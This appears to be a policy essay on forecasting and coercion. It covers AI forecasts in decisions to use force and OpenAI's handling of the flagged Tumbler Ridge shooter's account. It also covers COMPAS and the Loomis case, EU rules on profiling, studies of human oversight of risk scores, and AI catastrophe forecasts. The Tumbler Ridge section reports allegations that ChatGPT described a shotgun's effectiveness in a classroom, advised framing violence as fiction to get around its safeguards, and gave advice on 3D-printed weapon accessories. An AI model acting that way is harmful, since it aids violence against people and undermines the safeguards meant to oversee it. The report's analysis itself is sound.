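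They raise a well-known objection. In the 1980s, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and the officer on duty trusted his instinct over the machine. They answer that a debate about the future should not depend on past or present technology. But their case then depends on a forecaster that doesn't exist, and surprise attacks are too rare to test one.

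Roscini replies that Grimal and Pollard mistake probability for certainty. Chess has few pieces and fixed rules, while relations between states have countless variables, including the psychology of leaders. Data is also scarce because states have made relatively few armed attacks since 1945, in widely different circumstances. Even a certain forecast would not settle whether force was necessary, because a longer wait gives a state more time to avoid the attack peacefully. The proposal supports this point, because if Europa can prevent the attack with propaganda, the attack was not inevitable, and a treaty or better defences might also have prevented it.

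Better forecasting may also strengthen the case for waiting. A government that learns of a threat years ahead can move its forces, harden its bases and watch for the decisive signal. If these preparations raised a late response's chance of success from 90% to 98%, the forecast probability needed to justify striking now would rise from 80% to 95%.

Roscini thinks such systems could be used to look for alternatives to force, or to estimate whether a state that has attacked once will attack again, much as courts use tools to estimate reoffending. But Roscini argues that a report of a 90% likelihood of attack would not be enough by itself, and would at least have to include the grounds for that estimate. A government needs those grounds to judge whether there is another way to stop the attack.

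Katie Johnston takes a more conservative view in *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), a special volume of International Law Studies. In her view, AI may require lawyers to consider what imminence means for a new technology, as earlier weapons did, but it has little effect on the law about when states may resort to force. That law depends on whether an armed attack has happened or is about to happen, not on how or why somebody decided to launch it. A state that strikes because of a mistaken machine forecast therefore gets no special excuse, and an attack that a machine started can still be an armed attack.

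Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, considers the harder case of force that nobody intended. A state might send a drone to kill a terrorist abroad, and faulty facial recognition might lead it to kill a civilian instead. An enemy might also put stickers on a civilian building so that the system identifies it as military. Buchan asks whether the state has broken the ban on force in such cases, or whether a breach requires intention. Intention also matters to forecasts, because an intended attack is evidence that another may follow, while a malfunction is much weaker evidence of what the state will do next. The victim may be unable to tell them apart before it has to respond.

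### Forecasting what a strike will cost

The worked example treats the cost of striking as known, but it is a forecast too. If retaliation raised the cost from 40 to 70, striking now would be worse than never acting. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) examines two such forecasts, the prospect of success in war and the probability that a limited strike will escalate. Machines seem well suited to making them, partly because people have been so bad at it. In February 2022, experts in Russia and the West widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

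Renic doubts that AI would do much better. Troops and equipment are easy to count, but morale, will and luck are not, and American officials in Vietnam went wrong by relying on what they could count. The meaning of success also changes from war to war. An AI system could have correctly predicted NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011, but leaders would have learned little from that prediction about the country's later collapse.

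A machine that recommends options may also encourage people to choose action over inaction. Renic cites a report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets, in which an officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing the bombing. A system this fast can take away the time an early warning was supposed to provide. Webster's formula excuses a state that has no moment for deliberation, but a government could create that situation itself by adopting a process that leaves no time to think. Renic recommends deliberately keeping some slack in decisions about war, even if that makes them less efficient, so that people have time to weigh the political, legal and moral questions.

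## When an AI company's system flags a user as dangerous

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI staff reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken its rules and whether to tell the police. At the time, OpenAI referred users to the police only when it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It found no "credible and imminent planning", so it banned the account and did not contact the police.

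On 10 February 2026, eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed eight people. According to the Associated Press report *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the 18-year-old shot dead Van Rootselaar's mother and stepbrother at home, then killed a teaching assistant and five students aged 12 to 13 at the nearby school before dying of a self-inflicted gunshot wound. OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. After the shooter's name became public, the company discovered that Van Rootselaar had got round the ban by using a second account.

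### What OpenAI changed

Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister to explain the decision. She said the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. She also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated system should be.

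OpenAI had begun this revision several months before the letter, and so before the attack. O'Leary did not mention any new review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the old criteria.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process in more detail. Automated systems scan users' content and behaviour, and trained reviewers read the flagged material in context. The reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible risk" to others. The company has kept the word "imminent" but now requires less evidence of it, as some governments have done when justifying military strikes.

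OpenAI was right in June 2025 if "imminent" meant within days or weeks. But waiting for a clearer signal makes sense only if someone keeps watching. OpenAI cut off its main source of further evidence by banning the account, and it did not pass the case to anyone who could keep looking. It also did not notice the second account.

### A ban, a referral and a police visit

OpenAI's decision involved two separate acts, and a third would have been up to the police.

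| Act | Who decides | What they need to know | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The company | The user broke its rules | The user loses a service, and can appeal |
| Referral | The company | Violence is likely enough for police to look into | Police learn about private conversations and may visit |
| Police intervention | Police, sometimes a judge | Enough to meet the legal standard for a stop, search or arrest | The person may lose their privacy or liberty, or be hurt |

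An AI company can justify banning a user without forecasting whether they will hurt anyone, because it can read the conversation and be nearly certain that they broke a rule.

A referral rests on a forecast, but it can be justified at a much lower probability than an arrest, because the police can check the report and drop it. They may also know things the company doesn't. Van Rootselaar had a history of mental-health contacts with police, and an officer who combined those contacts with the chats would have had a better forecast than either OpenAI or the police had alone.

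This argument fails if police treat the referral as a finding that someone is dangerous. An officer who expects a would-be killer may draw a weapon on a person who was writing a crime novel. The company's threshold for referral should therefore depend on what the police usually do next, which the company doesn't control and may never learn.

OpenAI sends reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that reviews them and passes them to police. The material is illegal, so a reviewer can confirm the offence by looking at it. A reviewer of violent chats instead has to predict what the user will do, and no outside body checks that prediction before OpenAI refers the case to police.

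### An illustrative count of false referrals

When a system screens hundreds of millions of users for a rare crime, very few of the people it flags would commit it, for the same reasons that limit violence flags in bail courts. OpenAI has not published its system's error rates, so every figure in this example except the number of users is invented.

- ChatGPT has 800 million users. This follows from an OpenAI estimate reported by Vaswani, in *OpenAI Data Shows 560,000 ChatGPT Users Flag Signs of Psychosis Every Week*, which puts 560,000 people at 0.07% of weekly users.
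- One user in 10 million, or 80 people, will attempt a mass killing within a year.
- The automated system flags 90% of those 80 people and 0.1% of everyone else.
- Under a strict rule, reviewers refer 80% of the flagged attackers and 0.1% of the other flagged users. Under a looser rule, they refer 90% and 1%.

| Stage | Future attackers | Other users | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 72 | 800,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
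| Referral under the strict rule | 58 | 800 | 1 in 15 |
| Referral under the looser rule | 65 | 8,000 | 1 in 124 |

The automated flag alone is not a good enough reason to call the police, even though an attacker is 900 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else. Human review does most of the separating of attackers from harmless users. The looser rule catches about seven more attackers but also sends police the names of 7,200 more harmless people, so only about one in 1,000 of the extra referrals identifies an attacker.

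A 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack could still be enough to justify a referral. Suppose an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a polite visit from an officer, and the police stop one in four of the attackers referred to them. A referral is then worth making if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 2,500 (0.04%), and the looser rule meets that threshold. But some visits may end in injury or a wrongful arrest. If these raise the average harm of a referral to 50 times that of a polite visit, the threshold rises to 2%, and the looser rule does not meet it.

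The example probably makes the system look better than it is, because it assumes that nearly all future attackers reveal themselves to a chatbot. It also counts only mass killings. If it counted any act causing death or serious injury, and one user in 100,000 would commit one, 88% of strict referrals would be correct at the same error rates. But the error rates would change, because few people who seriously injure someone in a sudden fight will have discussed it with ChatGPT beforehand.

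### Lawsuits and a Canadian bill

British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In its complaint, the province argues, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Victims and their families had already sued in California. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of their claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. No court has tested the allegations.

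The province also asked for the chat records, and OpenAI refused. Some of what the public knows about them comes from an article in the magazine Mother Jones that does not describe its sources, summarized in The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). ChatGPT allegedly described vividly how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. A later media report alleged that ChatGPT also gave advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

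Canada's federal government has proposed Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill doesn't require the risk to be imminent.

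The bill's wording requires only reasonable suspicion, a low standard, of "a risk", which could be as small as the "probability" in the Texas death penalty statute. Read literally, it could cover a large share of angry conversations, so the commission would have to decide how much risk matters. The bill directs the commission to consider privacy and freedom of expression when making that decision.

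The bill relies more on guidelines and public disclosure than on orders to report. Chatbot companies would have to give the commission a safety plan that describes their criteria for notifying police, "if any", and states how many notifications they made. They would publish most of this, but not the circumstances of particular reports. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the House of Commons heritage committee was still hearing witnesses in early December 2026 and planned to turn to amendments in the new year.

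OpenAI already publishes some figures about its dealings with police. According to its *Trust & transparency*, OpenAI received 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the previous six months, when it handed over data in only one case. In the first half of 2026 it also made 126,597 reports to the child-protection clearing house. It gives no figure for how many people it has reported to the police as a danger to others.

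### Arguments over a lower bar

The main argument for referring more users to the police is that a phone call is a small burden compared with eight deaths. The company doesn't have to be right about the user, because the police will investigate and decide what to do. People planning violence also have no reason to tell a chatbot the date, so a rule that requires one will miss many of them. And a company that has decided to ban someone for violent content has already judged the case to be serious.

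Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a civil-liberties group, argues in an Epoch Times article on the bill's chatbot rules that companies facing vague duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will report doubtful cases to protect themselves. He says police would receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read, and users would learn to avoid subjects such as terrorism, crime and mental illness. He offers no measurements of these effects. His argument about penalties also applies more strongly to the bill's binding duties than to its guidelines on notifying the police.

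OpenAI's own rules illustrate the privacy argument. When police ask for a user's data, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. If the company volunteered conversations under a lower standard, police could receive data that they could not get by request. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights at stake.

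A lower bar could also do the most harm to people who need help. If 1% of the 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania wrote something that looked like a threat, reviewers would face 5,600 such cases a week. Most of these users would be harmless, and a visit from armed officers could frighten someone who already believes that people are after them. Others might stop telling the chatbot about their violent thoughts, and then it couldn't steer them towards help.

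Bill C-34 also includes a milder response. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Neilson objects that this would require companies to monitor every conversation. Under the bill, companies need not search proactively for harmful content, but a chatbot can't react to a threat unless something checks each message for one. However, the chatbot already processes every message, and it could offer a crisis line without any employee or police officer reading the conversation. This would do little to stop a user who has already decided to attack and ignores the offer.

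A private company is more likely to be held accountable for failing to report an attacker than for reporting a harmless person. The first error may bring lawsuits, hearings and years of bad publicity, while a harmless person who is reported may never learn why the police came. Judges have a similar incentive to detain too many defendants, but they must give reasons that a higher court can review. OpenAI lets users appeal bans, but it describes no way to contest a referral to the police. Before an attack, a company may instead be under pressure to report fewer people, because users value privacy and careful investigations cost money.

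### What one missed attack can show

Any threshold that spares most harmless users will miss some attackers. In the example, the strict rule misses about 22 of the 80 attackers even when everyone applies it correctly, so a single miss can't show that the rule was too strict.

To judge OpenAI's threshold for reporting users, we would need to know how many other accounts looked as worrying as Van Rootselaar's. If OpenAI banned ten such users in 2025 and one became a killer, it should have reported all ten. If it banned 100,000, reporting them all would have meant 99,999 mistaken referrals and one correct one. We can't infer the number from the attack, because the public hears only about the user who killed.

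OpenAI's assurance that it would now refer the account is weak evidence because the people who made that judgment already knew about the shooting. Almost any rule can be made loose enough to include one known case, but it is hard to know who else the rule would include.

The threshold may not have been the problem. If the province is right that reviewers wanted to call the police, the failure was in how managers applied the rule, and they might still have refused under a looser one. If the most alarming chats took place on the second account, the main failure was that OpenAI didn't notice a banned user had returned. It is also unknown whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the attack the following February, since the police already knew Van Rootselaar and might have found no grounds to act.

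The case does show that a future attacker may leave warning signs in chatbot conversations months before an attack, and that banning the user may do nothing to stop it.

Bill C-34 would supply part of the missing information by making companies count their reports to the police. But the number of reports doesn't show how many were right. The police would have to record what they found when they followed up each report, and someone would have to check what became of the users whom the company reviewed but did not report.

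## Laws that stop a score from deciding alone

OpenAI's staff read what its automated system flags before the company calls the police. Courts and legislatures have mostly set similar rules for official decisions. A machine's score may count, but a person must make the decision and have reasons besides the score.

### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

The best-known American ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

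The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison, or for how long. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

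Loomis argued that using the score had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, for three reasons.

- He couldn't check its accuracy, because the maker of COMPAS treats its formula as a trade secret. The court replied that he had seen the score and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and could have disputed them.
- He had a right to an individualized sentence, and the score described a group. The court agreed that it described a group, but thought that a judge who weighs it with other facts knows more about the individual.
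- COMPAS took his sex into account. The court held that this made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. He had not claimed a violation of equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination.

The court upheld the sentence but added that using a COMPAS score as "the determinative factor" at sentencing would raise due process problems. It did not have to decide such a case, because the trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

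For future cases, the court said that judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must include five warnings:

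- The maker has kept secret how the tool weighs facts and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its designers made it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

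None of these warnings gives an error rate. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" can't tell whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it.

The requirement of independent reasons is also weaker than it sounds. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, and the judge's other reasons included Loomis's history and his record under supervision. The same arrests could therefore count against him in both the score and the judge's other reasons.

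The court also left the word "determinative" unclear. Suppose the other evidence is evenly balanced and a high score tips the judge towards prison. The score was only one factor among several, but without it the offender would have avoided prison. If the court's rule allows this, scores can decide every close case. Otherwise a score can never change a result, and there is little reason to show it to the judge.

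### Europe's ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if they do so solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal data to predict things such as behaviour. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

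The ban exempts AI systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police who have a witness and phone records may use AI to help analyse them, but they may not run a city's residents through a model and investigate whoever scores highest. The Act's preamble lists traits that must not be enough to make someone a suspect, including nationality, number of children, debt and type of car.

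The European Commission published guidelines on the Act's bans in February 2025. One example they give of a banned system is a police tool that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Forecasts about places, such as which streets are likely to have burglaries, generally fall outside the ban because they don't assess a particular person. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on the ban.

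The ban puts into law something close to the distinction between statistical and individualized evidence. However accurate a profile is, the authorities need a fact connecting the person to a crime before they can use it. But the ban covers only assessments based "solely" on a profile. The Act classes systems that assess the risk of reoffending partly from other evidence as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and human oversight. A tool that scored offenders like Loomis would probably be in this category if the authorities combined its score with facts about the offence.

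A points tool that a clerk could add up by hand may fall entirely outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. This exclusion is strange, because a simple score can harm a defendant as much as a complicated one.

### When a probability is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A separate directive sets a similar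 rule for police and criminal courts.

Companies could easily get round Article 22 of the GDPR if one calculated a score and another nominally made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of her score, she asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the weights secret, and argued that the decision was the lender's.

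The court ruled that calculating the probability is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower would have no remedy, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA said it had made no decision.

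The test in *SCHUFA* is better than the one in *Loomis* because it depends on how people use a score. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court accepted the trial judge's assurance that the score had made no difference. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, a court could instead check how often judges imprison people with high scores and whether they treat otherwise similar people with low scores differently.

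That check would still be hard to interpret. If officials follow a score 95% of the time, they may be approving it without thought, or examining each case and usually agreeing. The European court did not say what percentage would count as strong reliance.

### A proposed American rule for machine evidence

In American federal trials, an expert's opinion must come from reliable methods, and the other side can cross-examine the expert. Neither protection clearly applies if a party presents a machine's output through a technician who knows only how to run the program. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, drafted a new Rule 707 to deal with this.

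According to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a page by the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first draft, which would have required machine output to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony. The Department of Justice dissented. Some public commenters said courts had no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

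In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, might be enough, and the other side would get reasonable notice. If nobody could explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find the result unreliable, unless an expert showed how developers had trained the system and that its error rate was low.

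The committee then decided not to seek comments on the new version until it had consulted technical experts. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), which opened for comment in August, does not list the rule among its proposals. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

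Even if judges adopted Rule 707, it would not protect someone in Loomis's position. The federal rules of evidence don't apply to sentencing or bail hearings. The Wisconsin Supreme Court gave the same reason for not considering his argument that COMPAS would fail the test for scientific evidence at trial. So the strictest checks apply at trial, but judges commonly use risk scores in hearings with looser rules. Rule 707 also governs only whether a jury may hear a machine's output, not whether that output can be enough for a verdict.

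### Does it help to have a person decide?

Laws that require a human decision assume that people will notice when a score is wrong. The most direct test comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment at a defendant's first hearing. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,891 cases from this trial. Seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were weak signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

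In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used the same trial to study whether the score made decisions more accurate. The judge could require cash bail or release a defendant on a signed promise to return. Researchers can't observe how a defendant required to pay cash would have behaved on a promise alone, but random assignment partly solves this problem.

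Suppose, with invented figures, that each group has 1,000 defendants and the judge requires cash from 300 in each. Of the 700 released on a promise, 120 get into new trouble in the group without scores and 100 in the group with scores. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would get into new trouble if released on a promise. So with the scores, the judge must have required cash from about 20 more of those people and about 20 fewer of the others.

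In the real trial, the tool's recommendations did not make the judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate. The tool would have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone, and so would a large language model that the researchers tested. This supports leaving the decision to a person, but it also suggests that the score added little. The trial covered one county, and a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

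*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges' bail decisions in other courts with what an algorithm would have achieved. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

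The strongest objection to relying on human discretion is Angelova and colleagues' finding that far more judges add mistakes than add information when they override a score. A law that requires a human decision gives both groups the same freedom. A court could tell them apart by recording every override and what happened next, but *Loomis* and Article 22 don't require that.

Discretion can also add unfairness. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, asked 340 judges to sentence a hypothetical offender, described to some as poor and to others as better off. Some judges also received a risk assessment.

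| Offender | Judges choosing jail or prison, no risk assessment | With the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 46% | 61% |
| Relatively well off | 60% | 44% |

The same risk information made judges harsher towards the poor offender and more lenient towards the wealthier one. The judges were responding to a written description of a hypothetical case, so the size of the effect could be different in real courts.

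The tools' defenders expected judges to make better decisions by combining scores with their own judgment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found little sign of this in Virginia. Sentences became longer for people with higher scores and shorter for people with lower scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were often lenient towards young offenders, who are more likely to reoffend. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have thought that young people deserve less punishment. Judges sentence for reasons other than risk, so overriding a score can be right even when it makes the prediction of reoffending less accurate.

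The opposite worry is that officials will simply obey the machine. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments that tested this in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other information, and learned that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. Advice of either kind may still influence people too much, and an experiment can't reproduce the pressure of a long queue of cases.

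A recommendation can also change how much blame a decision-maker faces for a mistake. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* examines bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient made leniency considerably more common in borderline cases. Albright argues that this is because a judge who follows the recommendation receives less of the blame if the defendant then commits a violent crime. A recommendation to detain could similarly shield a judge from blame for jailing someone, so a human decision-maker may have less reason to question a score than the law assumes.

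*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do the checking expected of them, and that their presence makes flawed tools look acceptable. Green would require an agency to show that a tool is suitable, and that human oversight of it works, before using it. That seems better than adopting a tool first and asking each judge to catch its errors.

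### What a person needs to contest a number

A defendant has more reason than anyone to look for mistakes in a score, but can find them only with the right information.

| Information | What the defendant could show | What Loomis had |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts | An arrest in the file belongs to someone else | A list of questions and answers |
| Weights | Correcting that arrest would lower the score | Nothing, because of trade secrecy |
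| Error rates | Most people with this label don't go on to offend | No validation study for Wisconsin |
| Reference class | The comparison group differs in ways that matter | A national sample, with few details |

The last two rows matter most for a rare harm. Even if every recorded fact is correct, a violence flag may be wrong for eight out of nine people flagged. Defendants can't discover that error rate from their own files, because it depends on what happened to other people. So a court that lets defendants check only the facts leaves out the main reason to doubt the flag. Loomis's expert witness testified that the sentencing judge didn't know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

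European law now gives people somewhat more. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the score. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it would have to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

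That kind of explanation suits a credit score better than a forecast of violence, because someone told that less debt would have earned them a loan can pay off debt, but a 19-year-old told that being 30 would have kept them out of jail can't change their age.

An AI forecaster has no fixed form or weights, so a defendant would need different records, showing what it searched for, which sources it read, what it concluded from them and how much its answer varied between runs. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, in its draft note to Rule 707, would have courts ask what records a system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators can get access to the system. Courts would also ask whether anyone has validated it in circumstances similar to the case.

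### A right to be an exception

Information about a score helps a person only if somebody has to act on their challenge. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, propose that authorities should not presume that a tool suits a particular person, even if it is accurate. If the possible harm is serious, they should presume that the person is an exception and act only when they are confident enough that the person is not. The person would not have to prove that the tool had made a mistake.

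Designers usually build and test tools for average performance, so every tool fits some people badly. A person may resemble few people in the data, or live somewhere the data doesn't cover. The formula may be too simple, or leave out a fact that matters, such as a new job. Different human judges make different mistakes, but if every court in a state uses one tool, it can misjudge the same person in the same way each time.

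The U.S. Supreme Court set a precedent in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) when it rejected mandatory death sentences because the sentencer must consider the individual offender's character and record. Cen and Raghavan would extend this individual consideration to other decisions in proportion to the harm. An authority would consider how far the tool takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is and how much damage a mistake would do. A brief look would be enough for a trivial decision.

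For a violence flag with an 11% hit rate, the presumption is accurate for most of the people flagged. The proposal is harder to apply to a flag that is right 90% of the time, because the authority can't tell which flagged people are in the other 10%. If it could, as Cen and Raghavan acknowledge, it would correct the tool. It has to look for facts that the tool left out, and the bail studies suggest that most judges don't do this well.

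The right also doesn't specify how confident a forecast must be to justify coercion, so someone still has to choose a threshold. A tool that takes more account of the individual needs more information about them. Defendants may have to hand over medical records or private messages to show the court that they are different, and those who refuse should not get a worse score for refusing.

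## Are forecasts of AI catastrophe good enough to restrict AI development?

Most objections to judging one person by what similar people have done don't apply to a law limiting AI development. The law would bind every company that trains models above a certain size, and indirectly the customers who would otherwise have used those models. There would be no individual defendant whose risk score a judge could misread. Like a speed limit, which also binds careful drivers, the law would bind developers whose models would never have hurt anyone.

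Those objections apply again if the rule singles people out by who they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A foreign researcher with harmless plans could do little to avoid the suspension, like the unemployed people under Justice Marshall's hypothetical curfew.

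For a rule that applies to everyone, the main question is whether the danger is likely enough to justify the burden.

### What forecasters have estimated

The best-known estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022, in which superforecasters and subject experts spent months trying to change each other's minds. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more.

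Participants also estimated the chance of extinction from any cause. The median was 6% for experts across all the subjects covered and 1% for superforecasters, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The institute now regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists answered for two scenarios for 2030, one in which progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and one in which progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

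| Year | Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% |
| 2022 | AI experts | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no date given | 5% |
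| 2026 | Panel experts, slow progress | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| 2026 | Panel experts, rapid progress | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The 2023 figure comes from 1,321 answers to a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average answer was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because some researchers gave very high figures. The same paper reports an average of 50.5% for a similar question asked at a public event at Harvard. People worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event, so that average probably reflects who attended more than how dangerous AI is.

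The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies widely between forecasts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as usual. In that study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A politician who quoted that 10% next to the tournament's 3% could be comparing events as different as a very costly cyberattack and human extinction.

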